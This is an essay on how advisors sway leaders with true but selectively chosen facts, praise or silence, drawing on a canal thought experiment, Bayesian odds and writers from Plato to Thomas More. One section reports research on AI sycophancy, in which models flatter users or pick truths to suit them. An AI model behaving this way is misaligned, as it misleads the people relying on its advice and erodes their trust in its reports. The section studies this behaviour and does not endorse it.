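# Flattery and catering to a principal's preferences: influence without falsehood

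## How an advisor can sway a leader without saying anything false

Catering means choosing what to tell a principal, the person who makes the decision, because it will please them. The principal may be a ruler, a minister or a chief executive. Some advisors who cater also lie, but others change the principal's decision while saying only what is true. They dwell on facts that suit the principal's plans, praise what the principal already thinks, or leave an unwelcome conclusion unspoken. Ancient moralists called such advisors flatterers, economists model the incentives that produce them, and AI researchers find similar behavior in the models they test. Philosophers still dispute whether this kind of influence is manipulation when every statement is true.

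### Four advisors and a canal

Suppose a head of government favors building a canal from an inland mining region to the sea. The ministry's file contains ten findings, all true. Four favor the canal: mine owners want a cheaper route to the coast, a development bank has offered a cheap loan, half the route follows an old riverbed, and a neighboring country will share the cost of dredging. The other six count against it. The river that would feed the locks runs too low in dry summers. The soil along the middle stretch leaks. Silt keeps closing the harbor at the seaward end. The barges now in use are too wide for the locks the budget allows, a parallel railway is adding capacity, and the two nearest comparable canals lose money. Anyone who weighed all ten findings would expect the canal never to earn enough in tolls to cover its upkeep. The leader has not read the file and asks an advisor for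 a briefing.

The *full reporter* presents all ten findings. The *selector* reports only the four favorable ones. This is agreeable emphasis, which means stressing the true facts that favor what the principal already leans toward. The *validator* reports all ten findings and no others, but adds warm approval. The validator says, truthfully, that the leader has twice overruled the experts on a large public work and been right both times, then adds that the canal shows the same good judgment.

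The *avoider* truthfully answers every question the leader asks. When asked, the avoider confirms that the bank will lend and that using the riverbed will save a good deal of digging. The avoider would also have given the right figure for summer water levels if the leader had asked. But the avoider doesn't mention that the canal will fail, because the leader never asks about it.

Suppose the leader would drop the plan after hearing the advisor who reports fully, but would go ahead after hearing any of the other three. Each of those three would then change what the government does without lying.

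### Why the case is hard

An advisor can lead a principal astray without lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the most widely accepted definition, on which a liar makes a statement that he or she disbelieves, intending someone else to believe it. None of the four advisors has done that, and their briefings contain no factual errors.

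Deception is broader than lying, since a true statement can create a false belief. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as the active use of truthful statements to give a misleading impression, and distinguishes it from lying by omission, which is passively leaving out relevant information. The selector seems to do a bit of both, actively choosing four true statements and staying silent about six others. The avoider looks more like a case of omission. The validator fits neither description well, because the leader has heard everything.

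An advisor also has to select what to report. A real file may run to thousands of pages, and a briefing that left nothing out would be useless, so selection cannot be wrong in itself. Even an advisor who reports every finding has to put one first. Surgeons similarly must describe an operation by either its 90 percent survival rate or its 10 percent death rate, and some evidence suggests that patients agree more readily when they hear the survival rate. Some writers conclude that choosing the framing deliberately is not manipulative, since the surgeon has to choose one anyway.

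*The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a man named Jones who is riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't help bumping into other passengers, and he uses the crush to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was unavoidable, but that doesn't excuse this one. The example weakens an advisor's natural defense for choosing which facts to present, "I had to leave something out", though it doesn't settle which ways of choosing are fair.

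Many leaders like agreement, and some have decent reasons to ask for it. A head of government who must defend the canal in parliament tomorrow may want only the four favorable findings, and an advisor who supplies them on request is doing something like a barrister's job. A leader who has decided after long thought may simply want encouragement. It is harder to accuse an advisor of imposing on someone who got what they asked for. But people who want agreement rarely want to be wrong. The leader likes hearing that the canal will succeed mostly because they want it to succeed, and an advisor can please them with that news while leading them to build one that fails.

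### Misled, manipulated, wronged

People who argue about such cases tend to treat three questions as one, even though the answers can differ: whether the advice misled the leader, whether the advisor manipulated the leader, and whether the advisor acted wrongly.

A briefing misleads a leader if it leaves the leader with a false belief, such as that the canal will make money, whatever anyone intended. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on lying, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects a talk on C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi has misled Paul but not deceived him, because they reserve "deceive" for intentional cases. So even the full reporter could mislead the leader with an unlucky phrase.

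It is unclear whether the avoider deceives a leader who had no view on whether the canal would be profitable and still has none after the briefing. Some philosophers count preventing a person from gaining a true belief as deception. Others reply that being ignorant is different from being mistaken, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga.

Manipulation is a form of influence that philosophers usually contrast with both coercion and rational persuasion, though they disagree about how to define it. As most people use the word, it does not require a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation lists charm, nagging and guilt trips among its everyday tactics, and a parent who gives in to a teenager's nagging for a new phone knows exactly what is going on. So the validator may still be manipulating the leader, even though the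 leader heard all ten findings. The selector may be too, even though the four findings were accurate, because the entry says that merely choosing which accurate facts to present, on a food label or in an advertisement, might be manipulative.

Whether an advisor has done wrong depends on what the advisor owes, and to whom. A common view among philosophers is that manipulation is presumptively wrong, but that circumstances can defeat or outweigh the presumption. The usual example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing the location of a bomb. Because the word "manipulation" usually carries disapproval, it is too easy to move from calling an advisor manipulative to calling the advisor's conduct wrong.

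An advisor can also do wrong without manipulating anyone, by breaking a rule of the job. Under the UK government's *Civil Service code*, officials who advise ministers must present the options and facts accurately, and must not ignore inconvenient facts or knowingly mislead. A British official who acted like the selector would break the code, whether or not the conduct counts as manipulation. The avoider probably would too, since the code also forbids officials to ignore relevant considerations, and the project's likely failure is highly relevant. The validator is harder to fault under the code, because officials may be warm as long as they base their advice on the evidence.

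The duty also varies with the role. The code exempts special advisers, the political appointees British ministers bring with them, from its requirements of objectivity and impartiality, but not from honesty. The same four-finding briefing might therefore be misconduct from a permanent official but ordinary work from a special adviser, provided the adviser did not knowingly mislead the minister. It could affect the minister's beliefs in the same way in both cases.

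### Priors, updating and one small sum

How far a briefing ought to move the leader is partly a matter of arithmetic. A person's confidence in a claim before some new evidence arrives is the prior, and the confidence after taking the evidence into account is the updated belief. Bayes' theorem, an elementary result in probability, connects the two. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a claim with a two-thirds chance of being true has odds of 2 to 1. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) states for odds, the rule is:

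updated odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally likely either way, so it should not change anyone's belief in the claim.

In the canal example, the claim is that the canal will succeed. Suppose the leader is keen on the canal but initially considers success and failure equally likely (prior odds of 1 to 1). Suppose also that each favorable finding is twice as probable if the canal will succeed as if it will fail (a ratio of 2), and that each unfavorable finding is half as probable (a ratio of 1/2). If the findings are independent of one another given whether the canal succeeds, the ratios multiply.

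- With all ten findings: 1 × 2⁴ × (1/2)⁶ = 16/64, or odds of 1 to 4. The chance of success is 20 percent.
- With the four favorable findings only: 1 × 2⁴ = 16, or odds of 16 to 1. The chance of success is about 94 percent.

A leader briefed by the selector can thus calculate correctly and still come out 94 percent sure of success when the full file points to failure. That figure holds only if the leader takes the four findings for the whole file or a fair sample of it. A leader who knew the selector's habits would need a different ratio, the probability that *this advisor* would deliver *this report* if the canal were going to succeed, divided by the probability of the same advisor delivering it if the canal were going to fail.

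Praise works the same way. If the validator would have praised the plan however bad it was, the praise is as probable with a doomed canal as with a sound one, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A leader who understood this would keep their estimate at 20 percent. If the validator withholds praise from bad plans, the same words are evidence that the plan is sound. The leader can't tell the two kinds of praise apart from the words alone, and one who wants the canal has a motive to treat the praise as evidence.

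### AI models as advisors

The question now also comes up about AI models, because a single model advises many people, including some who govern, and tends to agree with them. In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, cited an answer from Google's AI model Gemini to defend the attendance of two investigative agencies' chiefs at Cabinet meetings, while opposition politicians shared Gemini answers that they said supported their worries about the investigators' independence (Yi, 2026, *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics*). Lee said he had used the model to check points of law, not to decide how to govern.

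Researchers call this tendency sycophancy. An AI model is sycophantic if it agrees with, validates or praises its user more than the evidence warrants. Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, hold that agreement and warmth are not sycophantic in themselves. They also hold that a model can be sycophantic without making a factual error, because it can please its user through framing, omission or unearned praise. *Pander Score* (2026) offers a narrower definition for factual claims: a model panders if its support for a claim shifts with the user's apparent opinion more than any new evidence from the user would justify.

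Much of this comes from training. Developers train models on users' feedback, and users often reward answers they find agreeable, as Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Their models of conversation include a factual sycophant, which states only truths but, like the selector, picks them to suit the listener, each time choosing the one that best supports what the user has just said. A human selector, though, usually knows the purpose of the selection. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, describe human sycophancy as deliberate and self-interested, and AI sycophancy as a by-product of training data and design choices, with no aim of its own. If manipulation requires intent, an AI model may not be manipulating a leader even when it presents the same four findings as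 a manipulative courtier.

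## Flatterers and counselors in ancient and early modern writing

Greek and Roman moralists wrote at length about flatterers and identified them mostly by their aims. A person can have the wrong aim without saying anything false, so these accounts apply to the selector, the validator and the avoider as much as to liars. Writers on courts and princes discussed the related problem of the honest counselor, who needs the ruler to listen to something unwelcome.

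### Plato's cook and Aristotle's flatterer

In Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue from the early fourth century BC, Socrates tells Polus, a young student of public speaking, that rhetoric and cookery are both branches of flattery. He says that body and soul can each be in good condition or only seem to be. Four arts look after their real condition, and each has a flattering imitation.

| Cares for | Genuine art | Flattering imitation |
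|---|---|---|
| Body | Gymnastics | Self-adornment |
| Body | Medicine | Cookery |
| Soul | Legislation | Sophistry |
| Soul | Justice | Rhetoric |

In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates objects that flatterers aim at what is pleasant and ignore what is best. He also objects that they work by guesswork. A cook learns what people enjoy but can't explain what the food does to them, so Socrates calls cookery a knack rather than an art. If a cook and a doctor had to compete in front of children over who understood food, he says, the doctor would starve. Late in the dialogue, he says that he tells the Athenians what is best for them instead of what they enjoy hearing, so he expects to fare in court like a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children.

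None of this requires a lie. The pastry may taste exactly as good as the cook promised, but the cook falsely passes for someone who knows which foods are healthy. An advisor who hands over the four favorable findings and calls them a briefing also misrepresents their role. Socrates's second complaint, that the flatterer lacks knowledge, fits this advisor less well. To leave out the six findings that count against the canal, the advisor has to know which they are and why they matter, and so uses knowledge like the doctor's to please, as the cook does. Taken strictly, the definition instead covers a courtier who is good at sensing what pleases but never finds out whether the canal would work.

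Polus objects that orators are powerful because, like despots, they can have anyone they please killed or banished. Socrates answers that such people do whatever they think best but not what they wish, and that acting on an opinion without understanding is no great power. Much the same is true of the leader in the canal example, who gets the canal but not the profitable waterway they wanted.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle calls someone who is pleasant in the right way friendly. Someone who is too pleasant is obsequious if he has no further aim, and a flatterer if he seeks his own advantage. Aristotle treats truthfulness separately, and its failures are boasting and mock modesty. Flattery in his scheme is an excess of pleasantness, so a flatterer can tell the truth.

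If two people validate a leader in the same words, one because he wants a better post and the other because he can't bear to disappoint anybody, Aristotle would blame both but call only the first a flatterer. The difference hardly matters to the leader at the time, but it may matter later, because someone who flatters for advantage has no reason to continue once the leader loses office.

In his fuller discussion in Book IV, Aristotle also explains when a friendly person should cause pain. Obsequious people praise everything, oppose nothing, and think they have a duty never to hurt anyone they meet. The friendly person prefers to please but refuses when pleasing would be dishonorable or harmful. He opposes someone if going along would bring great injury and opposing them would cause only a little pain. The avoider clearly fails by that standard, because he spares a leader a bad afternoon by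 going along with a canal that never covers its upkeep.

### Plutarch's tests

Definitions by motive are of limited use to a ruler, who can't see motives. In *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to Tell a Flatterer from a Friend"), written around AD 100, Plutarch tries to find signs that a ruler can see. He addressed the work to Philopappus, a descendant of the kings of Commagene. Plutarch is most concerned about the flatterer who is sober and busy, wants to be in on every secret, and doesn't seem to flatter at all. He has little interest in the sponger who turns up for dinner. Praise and pleasantness don't distinguish the dangerous flatterer from a friend, because friends praise and are pleasant too.

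Plutarch thinks self-love helps the flatterer, because it makes everyone their own first and greatest flatterer. An outsider only has to confirm what the person already believes. The leader who wants the canal already believes most of what the selector will tell him in the briefing.

The first test is constancy. A friend likes the same things from one year to the next, while a flatterer adopts the tastes of whoever he is with. Plutarch says that when Plato was in favor at Syracuse, so many people were drawing geometrical diagrams that dust filled the palace of Dionysius, the city's ruler. When Dionysius tired of philosophy, the court went back to drink and foolish talk. Plutarch therefore suggests testing a companion by pretending to change your mind. If you criticize a friend whom you used to praise, a flatterer will say that he took a dislike to the man long ago. If you then praise the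 friend again, the flatterer will be delighted for him.

An advisor who never lies can't profess both opinions, but can still follow the leader back and forth by choosing which findings in the canal file to report. The advisor can present the six unfavorable findings when the leader feigns doubt and the four favorable ones when the leader's enthusiasm returns. Each briefing is accurate, but the test still works if the leader compares which facts the advisor presents each time instead of checking whether each fact is true. The leader must give no reasons for the change of mind, since an honest advisor may properly respond to a new argument. The test also requires at least two briefings, because a single one can't show what the advisor would have said to a leader who leaned the other way.

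Plutarch also recommends making absurd suggestions to see whether anyone objects. A lying flatterer will call them excellent, while a truthful one can remark that nobody has tried this before, or say nothing. Plutarch's test catches both, because he treats the failure to contradict as the sign of flattery. He also describes a speaker who breaks off in the middle of an argument because a rich man wants to speak, and people who start a debate so that they can be seen changing sides when someone powerful opposes them. In such cases, it matters whether a person gives way to experience or to rank. If an avoider argues freely with the engineers but goes quiet when the leader speaks, the leader can notice the difference.

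The next test is whether the person ever opposes you. Plutarch says that perfume and medicine can both smell pleasant, but perfume is made for its smell. A friend is like a physician who prescribes a pleasant bath one time and a stinking drug another, both for the patient's health. Plutarch advises valuing praise from people who are also willing to blame, and being suspicious of companions who never say anything painful. This test requires a record of past advice but no evidence of lying. Fifty briefings in a row may all be true, but if they all supported what the leader already favored, the pattern still needs explaining. One innocent explanation is that the leader is usually right, so the briefings worth rereading are those on questions where the leader turned out to be wrong.

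The validator is harder to test, because the leader has heard all ten findings. Plutarch suggests asking whether people are praising the deed or the person who did it. People who admire the deed will also praise it when that person is out of the room, and will praise anyone else who does the same. The test here is whether the validator would also have admired a rival minister's judgment for proposing this canal on the same ten findings.

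He also warns about flatterers who rename faults, calling extravagance liberality and cowardice self-preservation. The flatterers of Dionysius called his cruelty a hatred of wickedness. Someone who does this may still report every event accurately. Whether it is false to call a reckless plan "bold" is arguable, so a truthful advisor has a lot of freedom in choosing such words.

Plutarch says we can tell a friend from a flatterer better by whether a service aims to please or to help than by how eagerly it is offered. This is Plato's definition again, but Plutarch adds how each behaves. A flatterer makes excuses to avoid laborious or dangerous work but not disreputable work, while a friend does the reverse. The Athenian general Phocion told Antipater, who governed Macedon, that he could not serve him as both friend and flatterer. A modern leader might ask an advisor to keep the figures on summer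 water out of the cabinet paper. Nobody would have to lie, so an advisor whose only scruple is against lying would have no reason to refuse, but one who cares how things turn out for the leader would at least argue.

According to Plutarch, the difference between a friend and a flatterer shows most clearly in how they treat the principal's other friends. A friend wants the principal to have many friends, but a flatterer compares badly with true friends and so keeps them away, like the bad painter who painted some cocks and told his servant to chase live ones away from the canvas. If he can't keep them away, he cringes to them in public and slanders them in private. Medius, the leading flatterer at the court of Alexander the Great, taught that slander was worth trying even if the victim recovered, because the scar would remain. Plutarch blames such scars for the deaths of several of Alexander's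 companions, including the historian Callisthenes.

This may be the most useful of the tests against an advisor who tells only truths. Selecting facts works only while nobody else supplies the missing ones, so the selector and the avoider both have a motive to keep the river engineer out of the room. They can do it truthfully, by mentioning the engineer's real past mistakes. The validator has less to fear from the engineer, since the engineer's facts are already in the briefing. The test has false positives, because honest advisors have rivals too and some people deserve to be kept away from a head of government.

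Plutarch thinks the cleverest flatterers imitate frankness. People see frank speech as the mark of a friend, so the flatterer puts on a stern face and scolds, but only about trifles. He will attack a man violently over badly placed furniture or a neglected haircut, but say nothing when the man insults his own wife or squanders his fortune. One of the Ptolemies, the Greek kings of Egypt, liked to pose as a scholar, and his flatterers would dispute an obscure word with him until midnight, but none of them opposed his cruelty. Plutarch compares this to using a surgeon's lancet to trim the hair and nails of a patient who has tumors.

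Counterfeit frankness of this kind suits an advisor who never lies, because the small criticisms are usually correct. An advisor could sharply and correctly tell the leader that the canal's opening date clashes with a public holiday and that the draft speech is too long, but not mention that the river runs too low in dry summers. The leader would then think the advisor speaks up. This also defeats the earlier test, since the record now shows an advisor who often objects. To detect the tactic, the leader has to judge whether the objections are as serious as the plan's faults, which is impossible for a leader who hasn't read the file and doesn't know what those faults are.

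Plutarch describes two further kinds of sham rebuke. The first is a compliment presented as a complaint. A senator said that free men should speak frankly, then accused the emperor Tiberius of working too hard for Rome and neglecting his health. A truthful advisor could say the same to a leader who did overwork. In the second kind, the flatterer accuses a man of the opposite of his real vice. Courtiers called the extravagant Nero stingy, and told Antony, who was infatuated with Cleopatra, that he was treating her coldly. These charges are false, so an advisor limited to true statements cannot make them.

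Plutarch also warns friends against being harsh. He says that some people mistake abuse for frankness, and that badly timed blame drives people straight to flatterers. He compares frankness to a medicine that a friend has to give at the right moment and in the right dose. He thinks few people have the courage to be frank with their friends, and even fewer know how.

### Arranging a court against flatterers

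Writers on government were more interested in rules that would work on a whole court than in testing one man at a time. Han Fei, a Chinese prince and political thinker of the third century BC, belonged to the Legalist school, which relied on strict laws, rewards and punishments and expected little of human nature. In his chapter on the way of the ruler, included in Burton Watson's translation *Han Feizi*, he tells rulers to hide their preferences. If a ruler reveals his desires, his ministers "will put on the mask that pleases him". If he shows neither likes nor dislikes, they have nothing to match and will show what they are.

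In his essay "Of Counsel" (1625), the English statesman Francis Bacon advised kings presiding in council to be careful not to show their own inclinations. Otherwise, counselors would follow those inclinations and sing the king "a song of placebo" (*placebo* is Latin for "I shall please"). Bacon also thought kings should hear counselors both separately and together, because people speak more freely in private and more respectfully in front of others.

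Leaders can guard against agreeable emphasis in particular by hiding their preferences, since an adviser choosing which findings to report can't favor the agreeable ones without knowing what the leader wants. Many leaders can't do this because their preferences are already public, as when a head of government has campaigned on building a canal.

Han Fei's second safeguard, in Watson's translation, is to compare what ministers say with what happens. The ruler assigns a minister a task based on the minister's own proposal, then rewards him if the results match his words and punishes him if they don't. This works well against a minister who promises too much, but badly against the selector, who promised nothing. After the canal fails, it will still be true that the bank offered a cheap loan and that half the route follows an old riverbed. Han Fei seems to have seen the general problem, because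 he adds that a ruler should never let ministers speak words that can't be matched by results. A ruler who followed that rule would refuse the four findings and demand a forecast.

Niccolò Machiavelli discusses flatterers in chapter 23 of *The Prince*, written around 1513. He thinks a prince's only protection against them is to let people know that the truth won't offend him. But if everyone may tell him the truth, he loses their respect. Machiavelli therefore advises him to choose a few wise men and let only them speak freely, and only about what he asks. The prince should then decide for himself and stick to his decision. As a bad example he gives the emperor Maximilian, who kept his plans secret, consulted nobody, and abandoned the plans as soon as they came out and the people around him objected.

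Machiavelli's rule that counselors should speak only when asked would permit what the avoider did, which was to answer every question truthfully and never mention that the canal would fail. Machiavelli partly addresses this by telling the prince to ask about everything, listen patiently, and show anger on learning that anyone has held the truth back. But there are still questions a prince doesn't know enough to ask. Machiavelli more or less admits this at the end of the chapter, where he says that a prince who isn't wise himself can't be well advised unless he happens to fall into the hands of one very prudent man, who would soon take the state from him.

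### Pleasing the ruler in order to be heard

Most rulers have never arranged their courts this way, and honest counselors have to deal with the rulers they have. Han Fei knew this problem firsthand. According to Watson, he stuttered badly in an age that prized eloquence, and the king of his own state ignored his repeated letters of protest. So he wrote for ministers as well as rulers, and his essay "The Difficulties of Persuasion" contains much of the best case for catering.

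The hard part of persuasion, he says, is knowing the listener's mind and fitting one's words to it, rather than knowing the facts or having the nerve to state them. He tells of a rich man whose wall collapsed in the rain. The man's son and the old man next door both warned that thieves would get in. When thieves did, the family admired the son's wisdom and suspected the neighbor of the theft. Both had given the same true warning and differed only in their relationship to the family.

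Han Fei therefore tells the minister to work on his standing first. He should play up whatever the ruler is proud of and play down what he is ashamed of. If the ruler fancies himself as a planner, the minister shouldn't bring up his failures. To warn him off a dangerous policy, the minister should say openly that it will attract blame and hint that it will also hurt the ruler personally. After years of favor, the minister can oppose the ruler in argument without punishment and tell him plainly what will help and what will harm. Only then, Han Fei says, has persuasion reached its fulfillment. His model is the sage Yi Yin. In another chapter, Yi Yin fails seventy times to persuade King Tang and finally takes a job as a cook to get near him. Unlike Plato's cook, who competes with the doctor, Yi Yin uses cooking to get a hearing for good advice.

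Baldassare Castiglione, an Italian diplomat, arrived at a similar view in *The Book of the Courtier* (1528), a dialogue set at the court of Urbino. Most of the book describes the accomplishments that make a courtier charming. Cambridge University Library's *The Fickle Prince* raises roughly this awkward question about what the point of the courtier is if he perfects himself to please a prince who is a fool. Castiglione added a fourth book partly to answer it.

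In *The Fourth Book of the Courtier*, the nobleman Ottaviano Fregoso says that a courtier should use charm to win the prince's favor so completely that he can tell the prince the truth about everything he needs to know, and oppose him when he is about to do wrong. Ottaviano compares this to a doctor smearing something sweet around the rim of a cup so that a sick child will drink bitter medicine. He says that bad men who use the same gifts to corrupt a prince are poisoning the public fountain rather than a single cup.

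The defense is that a truth helps nobody if the ruler won't listen to it. Rulers listen to people they like and trust, and people come to be liked partly by being agreeable. If a counselor is too proud to be agreeable, he leaves the ruler with the flatterers. Plutarch would accept a mild version of this argument. He says that we take criticism better from someone who praises us readily, because we assume that such a person criticizes only when he must.

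Plutarch and Castiglione disagree about who was to blame for Callisthenes' death. Plutarch blames the flatterers for turning Alexander against him, while Castiglione's Ottaviano says Callisthenes lost his life, and did Alexander no good, because he told the bare truth without any courtliness.

The argument is strong, but it covers less catering than it first appears to. In each version, the listener still receives the medicine. An advisor who opens with the cheap loan and the old riverbed, and then says that the river will be too low to work the locks, has sweetened it. The selector gives the good news and withholds the bad. The validator reports the six bad findings, but warm praise for the canal makes them easier to ignore, whereas the sweetening was supposed to make them easier to accept. These writers also don't claim that the method is wholly honest. Ottaviano calls it a beneficial deception,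 and Han Fei tells ministers to let the ruler build on their ideas while pretending not to notice.

### What happens to the counselor

The best-known reply is in Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516). In Book I, a character called More urges Raphael Hythloday, a well-traveled philosopher, to enter a prince's service because good advice at court could greatly benefit mankind. Hythloday answers with thought experiments. In one, he sits on the French king's council while the others plan conquests in Italy, and he tells the king to look after the kingdom he has, which is already big enough. When Hythloday asks how the other councillors would take this advice, the character More answers, "Not very well, I'm sure."

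More then recommends what he calls an indirect approach. A counselor shouldn't force strange ideas on people who have made up their minds, any more than an actor should recite tragedy in the middle of a comedy. He should be tactful, and if he can't turn something to good, he should make it as little bad as possible. More argues that a counselor shouldn't give up because he can't control what happens, just as a sailor shouldn't abandon a ship in a storm because he can't control the winds.

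Hythloday answers that if he tried to cure other people's madness in this way, he would end up raving along with them. He adds that council members cannot stay tactfully silent, because they must openly approve the worst proposals, and anyone who praised a wicked plan only faintly would pass for a spy or even a traitor. Finally, his colleagues would either corrupt him or, if he stayed honest, use his integrity to hide their own wickedness.

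If Hythloday is right about faint praise, a counselor at such a court cannot cater for long without lying. He may keep quiet about a bad plan at first, but the others will notice his silence, and he will have to openly praise or oppose the plan. How many councils work this way is a factual question. Hythloday's French council is a satire, and plenty of real ones have tolerated a member who says little.

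His last answer is harder to avoid. A leader infers nothing from a known flatterer's silence, but takes silence from someone who usually objects as a sign that there is nothing to object to. So the more honest an advisor's reputation, the more damage the advisor can do by leaving something out.

These books offer only stories as evidence of whether pleasing a ruler changes a person's character. In More's dialogue, Hythloday recalls dining with Cardinal Morton, then Lord Chancellor of England, and proposing milder punishments for thieves. The company scoffed. When the cardinal said the idea might be worth trying, they all praised it, especially a small addition he had made. None of them seems to have felt any discomfort. Eylon and Heyd (2008), two modern philosophers, likewise hold in *Flattery* that even cynical flatterers become obsequious once flattering is a habit.

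A counselor can also be captured more slowly, by always intending to speak and never doing it. Favor takes years to build and one unwelcome truth might lose it, so the counselor always has a reason to save it for a more important matter. A story in Han Fei suggests a reason not to wait too long, which is that favor may disappear before the counselor uses it, although Han Fei draws a different moral. Mi Zixia, a favorite of the ruler of Wei, once took the ruler's carriage without permission and once gave him a half-eaten peach, and the ruler praised his devotion both times. When the ruler's affection cooled, he remembered both acts as crimes.

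The political scientist Peter Moody, in *Han Feizi on How to Get Your Way*, finds a deeper problem. Han Fei's system needs a ruler whom nobody can sway through his private desires, yet Han Fei teaches good ministers to sway him that way. A ruler who responds to such methods will respond to them from anyone, whatever the motive. And if everyone looks out for himself, as Han Fei believes, it isn't clear where good ministers would come from. It may be a mistake to expect Han Fei to be consistent, since Yuri Pines, a historian of early China, finds that many of his statements contradict one another. But the problem arises outside Legalism too, because a loyal counselor who spends years pleasing a ruler behaves like a flatterer during that time, and the ruler can't tell which of them will eventually tell him the truth.

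Castiglione's Ottaviano does set a limit, saying that a courtier who finds his prince beyond correction should leave, as Plato gave up on Dionysius. A counselor who claims to be pleasing the ruler for a good purpose should therefore be able to say what the unwelcome truth is, when the ruler will hear it, and what the counselor will do if the ruler refuses to listen.

More took the advice he had given Hythloday. He entered Henry VIII's service soon after *Utopia* appeared, became Lord Chancellor in 1529, and resigned in 1532 as the king was taking control of the English church. He then tried to survive by saying nothing about the king's claim to be head of the church. At his trial for treason in 1535, he argued that the law takes silence for consent. The argument failed because everyone in the room knew what he thought, and the king had him beheaded. The avoider's silence about the canal,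 by contrast, works only because the leader does not know what the avoider thinks.

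## True praise, chosen emphasis and silence

The validator, the selector and the avoider in the canal example mislead the leader in different ways. The selector uses agreeable emphasis. The validator uses *validation*, expressing approval of the principal's view, plan or character because the principal will like hearing it. Validation is truthful if its facts are right and the advisor holds the opinions expressed. The avoider uses *avoidance*, leaving out a true and relevant conclusion because the principal would not welcome it.

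Whether an advisor is catering depends on the advisor's reason. An advisor who praises a plan because it is good, or drops a finding because it is trivial, isn't catering, even if the leader is delighted. These forms of catering often occur together, since an advisor who hides six findings usually hides the conclusion they point to. But an advisor could read out all ten findings and never mention that together they make a decisive case against the canal, which would be avoidance without selection of evidence.

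### True praise

Eylon and Heyd think a flatterer's praise is worthless as testimony even when it is true. Unlike gold coins, which keep their value when used to bribe an official, a compliment given to win favor is counterfeit in their view. They argue that a true compliment from a flatterer transmits no knowledge, even if the flatterer knows it is true, judges such matters well and has a reputation for reliability. The flatterer spoke only to gain something, and might just as well have given a false compliment if that had been useful.

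They divide flatterers roughly as Aristotle did, into manipulative ones, who want a particular benefit, and obsequious ones, with most real flatterers somewhere in between. But their obsequious flatterer also wants something, the attention and closeness of someone of higher rank. He partly means his praise and doesn't fully see his own motives. We tend to resent the manipulative type and pity the obsequious one. An obsequious advisor may be harder for a leader to catch because he is less insincere. Wittig, in *Some Notes on Flattery*, suggests that we ask people why they praise us, since asking whether they mean it doesn't settle the matter. An obsequious flatterer could honestly answer that he does.

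Some numbers help to test the claim that such praise is worthless. Suppose that half the plans reaching a leader are good. An honest advisor praises every good plan and, by mistake, 10 percent of the bad ones. A flatterer also praises every good plan, but praises 90 percent of the bad ones too. Out of 100 plans, the results are:

| | Honest advisor | Flatterer |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans praised (of 50) | 50 | 50 |
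| Bad plans praised (of 50) | 5 | 45 |
| Chance that a praised plan is good | 91% | 53% |

The honest advisor's praise has a likelihood ratio of 1 divided by 0.1, or 10, which raises a 50 percent belief to 91 percent. The flatterer's has a ratio of 1 divided by 0.9, or about 1.1, which raises the same belief only to 53 percent. The flatterer's praise is therefore weak evidence, though it would be worthless only if he praised every bad plan as well. When he withholds praise from a plan, the leader learns that it is bad, because the flatterer withholds praise from only five plans in a hundred and all five are bad.

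Eylon and Heyd could reply that a 53 percent belief is far from knowledge. That's true, but a leader deciding whether to build something mostly needs the odds. Eylon and Heyd also assume a flatterer who would have lied if lying had been useful, unlike an advisor who never lies. When the validator says that the leader has twice overruled the experts and been right, the leader can rely on that fact but can't infer from it that the canal is a good plan.

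A leader who knows that the advisor is a flatterer moves from 50 to 53 percent and comes to no harm. The harm comes from mistaking the flatterer for the honest advisor and moving to 91. In the canal example, the ten findings together left a 20 percent chance of success, or odds of 1 to 4. If the leader takes the validator's praise for an honest expert's separate judgment, the odds become 10 to 4, and the chance of success rises to 71 percent. If the leader correctly discounts it as a flatterer's, the chance rises only to 22 percent. The validator can therefore reverse the decision without hiding anything. (This assumes that the praise draws on knowledge beyond the ten findings. If it is only a reaction to them, it should count for nothing, whoever gives it.)

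Honest advisors' praise also loses weight. A leader who can't tell the two types of advisor apart, and thinks them equally common, should treat any praise as having a ratio of 2 and move from 50 percent to 67 percent, even when the praise comes from an honest advisor and would justify 91 percent. Eylon and Heyd observe that some powerful people become so suspicious that they can't accept any compliment.

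True praise can also change what a leader values. Blank (2015), in *Mary Astell on Flattery and Self-Esteem*, finds this idea in Astell, an English writer of the 1690s. Astell was writing about men who praised women for their power to attract men, so that women overrated that power and underrated their virtue and judgment. On Blank's reading, a flatterer who decides which qualities deserve praise holds the higher position, whatever his social rank, whereas Eylon and Heyd say that flattery normally goes upward, from subordinate to superior. The validator praises the leader for overruling experts. A leader who hears this often enough may come to see overruling experts as a merit in itself, and then the river engineer's objections make the canal more attractive.

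### Chosen emphasis

In *Paltering*, Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009) give two examples from their own lives of misleading with the truth. One of them makes furniture. If a friend admires a desk in his office that he bought in a shop, and he says "thank you", he palters by letting the friend think he made it. The other plays tournament bridge, and could palter by saying that he reached the finals of a world championship without adding that a sizable fraction of the pairs do.

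Agreeable emphasis overlaps with paltering but differs in intent. A palterer intends to create a false impression, while the selector intends to please, and may believe that the canal will work or may never have thought about it. A selector who knows that the canal will fail and wants the leader to think otherwise is doing both.

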